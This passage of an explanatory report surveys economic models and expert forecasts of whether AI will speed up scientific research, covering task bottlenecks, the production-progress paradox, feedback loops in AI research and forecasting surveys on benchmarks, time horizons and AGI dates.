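| All current machine tasks become infinitely productive | 2.25 |
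| Machines take over all human tasks but are no more productive than now | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 50% of human tasks | 9 |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, no matter how capable it is. He expects this to be easier in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, than in drug development or particle physics.

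The largest figures also depend on the assumption that machines are infinitely productive at every task they perform, including the work of microscopes and particle accelerators. These figures describe only the initial jump in the pace of research. If φ is below 1, as past data on economic growth and computer chips suggest, the growth rate later falls back as further improvements become harder to find.

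The results are very sensitive to θ. Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Ahmadpoor that estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a typical value of about −1. But that study examined differences in the people on research teams, so the value for AI could be different. If θ were −0.5, automating 90% of human tasks would speed up progress by a factor of 3,375, compared with 225 at θ = −1.

Past advances suggest that bottlenecks are strong. Computers can do a calculation in a minute that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet economics research has not sped up to match. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, comparing that achievement to doing a billion years of PhD work in one year. Jones cites AlphaFold as a huge gain on one task that did little by itself to speed up drug design.

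In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) multiply together a research team's productivity at choosing questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing to get its overall productivity. A weak stage still lowers the result, but a hundredfold gain at any one stage makes the whole process 100 times as productive, so there is no ceiling like Jones's. But they expect human judgement to remain necessary at some stages for the next ten years or so, which would limit the gains in practice.

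They place themselves between two well-known predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise economy-wide productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but he leaves out its effects on science. Amodei's prediction amounts to a tenfold speed-up. In Jones's model with θ = −1, AI would have to take over more than half of what biologists do to achieve that.

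Much smaller gains would still matter. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, people would be about 50 times as rich as today after 150 years, rather than about 15 times.

### What a benchmark would have to measure

Jones proposes using benchmarks to estimate the quantities in his model. An evaluator would first choose a research outcome and list the tasks that lead to it. The evaluator would then measure how well people and AI do each task, and at what cost. The comparison for one task is

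relative advantage of AI = (AI's correct results per dollar) / (a person's correct results per dollar)

Laboratories would use AI for tasks where its advantage, an expert's cost per correct answer divided by AI's, is above 1. Suppose an AI system's analysis costs $5 and is right 28.7% of the time, which is GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on GeneBench-Pro. Each correct answer then costs about $17. If an expert charges $3,000 and is always right, AI's advantage is about 170. But if a scientist has to spend $1,000 worth of time checking each AI answer, AI's cost per correct answer rises to about $3,500, and the expert is cheaper.

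Benchmarks are usually scored by the percentage of correct answers, which makes such estimates harder. Jones considers this average reasonable for an exam but misleading for work in which one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose two agents both average 80% on a test of five research stages. Agent A is right 80% of the time at every stage, while agent B is always right at four stages and always wrong at the fifth. Working alone, A completes about a third of projects and B completes none. But a laboratory can give B's weak stage to a person and trust B with the rest, whereas someone has to check all of A's work. Separate scores for each stage would therefore help a forecaster more than the average.

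Jones cites PaperBench as a benchmark that already has much of the necessary detail. It tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system completed 21% of them in 2025. This is a rough estimate of the share of replication work that AI could take over at the time, but a poor estimate for research as a whole, because someone else had already chosen the questions and found the methods.

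The hardest quantity to measure is θ. Jones suggests experiments in which evaluators vary the effort put into each task and observe how the final result changes. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide this evidence because they only score a system's answers.

### Whether more research output means more progress

Economic models usually assume that a laboratory with more output helps its field. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this assumption in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025). They point out that the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

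Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the enormous growth in research. About 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%. Economists found that keeping up the same pace of progress in semiconductors, farming and medicine took more and more researchers.

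Each measure has weaknesses. Prize committees may take longer to recognise good work, and one measure of how "disruptive" papers are does not identify AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that progress has clearly declined relative to the number of researchers and papers, but that a decline in overall progress is less clear.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that publishing too many papers may itself slow science. Researchers can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, they concentrate on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward frequent publication, which encourages safe projects. If AI makes papers easier to write, both problems could get worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

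A field's limited capacity to check results could have a similar effect. Suppose a field receives 100 papers a month and can check all of them, and 50 are valid. AI then doubles the number of papers to 200, of which 60 are valid. If reviewers check 100 of them at random, they confirm 30 valid results on average. The field produces more valid papers but confirms 40% fewer. If AI also doubled the capacity for checking, the field would confirm all 60.

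Errors in AI-based research are common and hard to catch, so the risk that AI will slow science is more than theoretical. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before generative AI. Few reviewers check code, and 93% of about 1,800 biomedical papers that promised to share their data did not. These figures don't show that AI has slowed science overall.

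Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could solve problems without improving people's understanding. They cite the mathematician William Thurston, who proved the main theorems in one area of geometry so quickly that others left it, although many interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and few prizes were left for newcomers. AI could have the same effect on many more fields.

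Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that AI agents remove the limit that the supply of talented scientists places on research. Societies can train only so many of these scientists, and the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands. The blog cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has lowered the average ability of US researchers by 37–53%. Companies can run more copies of a good AI agent by building more data centres. Agents also don't need decades of training, and they can read far more of the literature than any person.

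The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is consistent with both sides' views. If discoveries are getting harder, additional researchers have kept progress from falling, and millions of AI researchers could speed it up. But if overproduction is to blame, they would make the slowdown worse. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate somewhat favours the optimists, because it attributes part of the decline to a problem that identical copies of a capable agent would not have.

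But adding AI researchers doesn't remove the other bottlenecks. In an OpenAI project the blog cites, thousands of agents analysed the effects of switching off genes in mouse brain cells. OpenAI estimated that comparable work would have taken people months to a year. The agents produced a list of leads that laboratories still have to test. The blog also argues that AI will remove the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, but notes that this delay is typically short. If theory took one year of a ten-year cycle, eliminating it would speed up the cycle by only 11%.

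According to the blog, some essential human task may remain, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, but probably not for much longer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI like the models of July 2025, while AI company leaders are predicting what very different future systems will do. That is a fair criticism of their essay as a long-term forecast, but it matters less for the next few years because journals, universities and funding bodies change more slowly than models.

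The optimistic case is strongest where computers can easily check results, as with formal proofs in mathematics, while the case for overproduction is stronger where checking takes months and journals reward quantity. In software, AI raised coding activity far more than releases, which fits the idea of a bottleneck but doesn't show that progress fell. To find out whether it did, Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to ask how a tool affects researchers' understanding and the field, as well as how much time it saves. They say that only measures of time and quality currently count as evaluation, and that there are no established methods for assessing the other effects.

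### Feedback in AI research

The models above leave out a feedback loop in AI research: AI systems can find better algorithms, which in turn improve the next systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of people and a fixed supply of computing power. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

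Their condition multiplies the strength of each step in the loop:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, at about 6.5, which implies that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. The feedback loop between AI capability and research would then sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

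Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that period Anthropic's engineers went from seeing little clear benefit to reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. At that rate, seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9, but effort would have to triple for algorithms to keep improving at the same pace. The team therefore concludes that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

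The fourfold gain is probably too high, as the team says, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. The team also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, if everything else stayed the same. The threshold would rise again if research resources have also grown faster than threefold. They may well be growing faster now, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

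Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration after it starts. The team cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If agents propose ten times as many experiments but the company has the same number of chips, most of the proposals will have to wait. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that training requires. If two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost no computing power, efficiency doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

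Biology lacks most of the feedback found in AI research, where a better training method can improve the agents that search for the next one. A new cancer drug doesn't make the next chemist more capable. AI researchers also rarely have to wait for cells, animals or patients. With more money, they can buy chips to test more ideas, but money can't shorten a three-month clinical follow-up.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate research in areas where computers can check results quickly, such as software and mathematics, than across all fields. They suggest that AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and help find new materials through computational chemistry while messier fields advance slowly. Biology would still benefit from better AI developed outside the field, but a laboratory whose cells take four months to grow would need a different experiment to benefit fully.

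## What forecasters expect and how they use benchmarks

Cunningham and colleagues could only estimate roughly whether AI research is close to a self-sustaining acceleration, because AI companies publish few of the figures needed for the calculation. In forecasting surveys, people instead turn whatever evidence they have into a probability or a date.

### Six years of progress in two

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), on whether AI could make six years' worth of progress in two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey's results.

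METR asked 18 people for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Eight were experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and their median answer was 20%. The other ten were "superforecasters", people without special knowledge of AI who had been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. Their median answer was 8%.

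The deadline makes the threshold hard to meet, because the last two-year period that fits is 2027 and 2028. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, and 2027 is a normal year, then it would have to grow by a factor of g⁵ in 2028. Someone who expects a dramatic acceleration to begin in 2029 should therefore give a very low probability. The 20% covers only a tripling in the pace of AI research by the deadline and excludes any that comes later.

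METR then asked how the answers would change if evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight these answers give to the result:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if progress accelerates) / P(result if it doesn't)

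Going from 8% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A superforecaster who gave those two answers would consider success on month-long projects 2.5 times as likely in a world where progress accelerates as in one where it doesn't. Success would therefore be moderate evidence of acceleration, but it would still leave an 82% chance of no such acceleration before 2029. For the experts, the odds rise by only 3%.

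The experts may have moved so little because they already expected AI to succeed on such projects, or because they thought success would make little difference. But when METR asked them to assume a consensus among specialists that AI can replace human researchers, they considered acceleration more likely than not. They apparently think an AI system could win at month-long projects without being able to do a researcher's whole job. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even under this condition.

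Neither group gave much weight to above-human scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks that take people about a day. Many participants already expected models to saturate it by 2027, so seeing that happen wouldn't change their minds much. One participant also thought developers would train their models to the test, perhaps unintentionally. Another doubted that RE-Bench captures novelty and open-ended planning. METR sees the contrast with the month-long projects as partial support for using longer tasks to predict automation, but acknowledges that the projects may differ from RE-Bench in other ways that matter to forecasters.

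These answers don't show how much acceleration the participants think better AI would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to illustrate the problem. People who ask how the economy will do if one party wins usually want to know what the victory would cause, but a conditional forecast also reflects everything else that tends to accompany a victory. AI is more likely to master month-long projects by 2027 if developers have plenty of money and chips, and those resources would increase effective compute even if AI did no research.

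With only 18 participants, the survey gives a rough picture at best. METR says that the experts were not representative of the field and that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The two groups also had different scenarios in mind, since experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this.

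### Forecasts of benchmark scores

FRI also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members receive new questions every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy think tank staff.

In a survey on AI research and development in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median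 expert predicted.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, as a commenter on FRI's post pointed out. When FRI asked the question, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. Even a model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The benchmark also gets new sets of problems, and FRI notes that models may score lower on later sets. FRI's forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or higher, because it is based on the best score.

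FRI reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and for OSWorld, a test of computer use. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons a few dozen participants gave, Epoch thinks that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and that others had expected companies to be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores.

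The panel was similarly reluctant to extend a trend when forecasting METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than METR's long-run average since 2019. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

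The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months from Mythos's result, it would reach eight hours around the end of October 2026, or about three months later at the slow rate since 2019. Oddly, the experts' two medians together imply rapid growth in 2026, followed by a single doubling that takes roughly two and a half to three years. Medians for different questions can come from different people, so this doesn't show that any single expert was inconsistent.

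### Whether low score forecasts mean low acceleration forecasts

Someone who underestimates benchmark scores will also underestimate research acceleration only if their forecast depends heavily on scores. In the pilot survey, superforecasters put the chance of acceleration at 18% even if AI succeeded at month-long projects, which would be far stronger evidence than a surprising score on 15 coding problems. Learning that they were wrong about that capability would barely change the experts' forecasts.

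A forecaster can underestimate how soon models will saturate a test and overestimate what saturation would mean for research, and the two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose she gives a test a 30% chance of being saturated by 2027, and thinks saturation would mean a 50% chance that research doubles its pace. If she thinks research can't double its pace any other way, her forecast for a doubling is 15%. Models then saturate the test, and she raises her forecast to 50%. But if saturation really means only a 10% chance of a doubling, her first forecast was more accurate.

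There is some evidence of this second kind of mistake. Most of the AI researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected a significant speed-up once models solved the engineering tests of the time. Models have nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no clear jump.

Forecasters have slightly raised their general expectations of AI. FRI asked in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale measures effects on society as a whole, so a forecaster could choose a higher level without expecting science to go faster.

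### Dates for automated research and AGI

The best-known dates for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they refer to different events. OpenAI has set a target for automating AI research. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that more than 20 researchers discuss research automation in a September 2026 paper. FRI's panel gave dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues report a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

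| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| The September 2026 paper | AI can automate research projects that take months | Mid-2028 (on some tentative extrapolations) |
| FRI's superforecasters | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2047 (median, if this happens before 2100) |
| FRI's experts | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2050 (median, if this happens before 2100) |
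| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company has a commercial interest in appearing likely to meet it. OpenAI also decides what counts as an automated researcher, just as it decided what counted as a research intern when it announced that it had reached that goal. Its own records suggest the target is ambitious. The rough calculation from those records gave a 50% time horizon of about 2.4 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would be around 25 hours in March 2028, or about three working days. OpenAI could still meet its target if progress speeds up or it defines the goal loosely.

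The mid-2028 date for months-long projects fits the trend on benchmark tasks better than it fits OpenAI's records of everyday research tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success to be at least 16 hours. If that doubles every 4.2 months, it will reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in early 2028. If OpenAI's figure of 2.4 hours doubles every five months, it will reach 500 hours around the end of 2029, almost two years later.

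The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, also follows METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that these double every 4 to 4.5 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from Mythos's level, it would reach a month of full-time work between April and July 2028, though this simple extrapolation is not the group's forecast. The group's reputation is at stake in this question because its scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years.

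FRI's panel set a much higher standard. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. AI could automate most AI research years before it met this standard in law, teaching and every other such occupation.

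The years 2047 and 2050 also make AGI seem nearer than the panel believes it is, because they apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Combining the medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance would not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Panel members who expect slow progress often argue that today's language models can't produce deep new ideas or reliably recognise what they don't know, and that AI will need new architectures. The median expert predicted that 55% of the panel would still call metacognition, a system's awareness of the limits of its own knowledge, a serious limitation in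 2030. Most panel members have less to gain from fast progress than AI company leaders do, but the benchmark results suggest that many of them underestimate short-term progress.

Long-range forecasts are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2047 median in the survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before, and that rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The surveyed researchers put full automation of labour 69 years after machines outperform humans at every task. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to put a system to use everywhere after inventing it.

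Only part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes in its report on a July 2025 workshop that some observers see this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

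### Forecasts for science at large

None of the dates above is a forecast of when research in physics, medicine or chemistry will speed up. In August and September 2025, FRI asked its panel three questions about science in general. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI will have solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
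| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that involve AI | not asked | about 30% | not asked |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, only one of which was solved in the prize's first 25 years. Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same benchmarks. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to rising FrontierMath scores. Those who gave low probabilities replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take an entire career. Several also noted that models were solving less than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

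That last argument is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the tier a year later. OpenAI has also claimed a result on Navier–Stokes, one of the seven problems. But the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities thought this made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, regardless of AI's abilities. If the question resolves only after an award, AI could solve a problem in 2026 and the 2027 question would still resolve as "no".

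The experts expected the share of papers that involve AI to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030, growing by a similar factor in eight years as it had in the previous 37. This share measures how widely scientists use AI, but laboratories could use AI in every paper without making discoveries any faster. It could also miss some use, because it is based on abstracts, and some forecasters expect AI to become so common that scientists stop mentioning it there.

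The drug question comes closer to measuring results. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts for 2040, with a median of 45% compared with 25%, although they are usually more cautious. The optimists noted that AI-discovered drugs had done well in the first phase of clinical trials. Sceptics replied that the early drugs had succeeded at only ordinary rates in the second phase, and that a drug typically takes more than ten years to be approved.

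Even a 45% share would not prove that AI had sped up drug development. If companies bring 50 new drugs to market each year, and AI replaces older methods in finding half of them, the total is still 50. To forecast acceleration, forecasters would have to predict how many effective drugs reach patients, or how long each one takes to get there.
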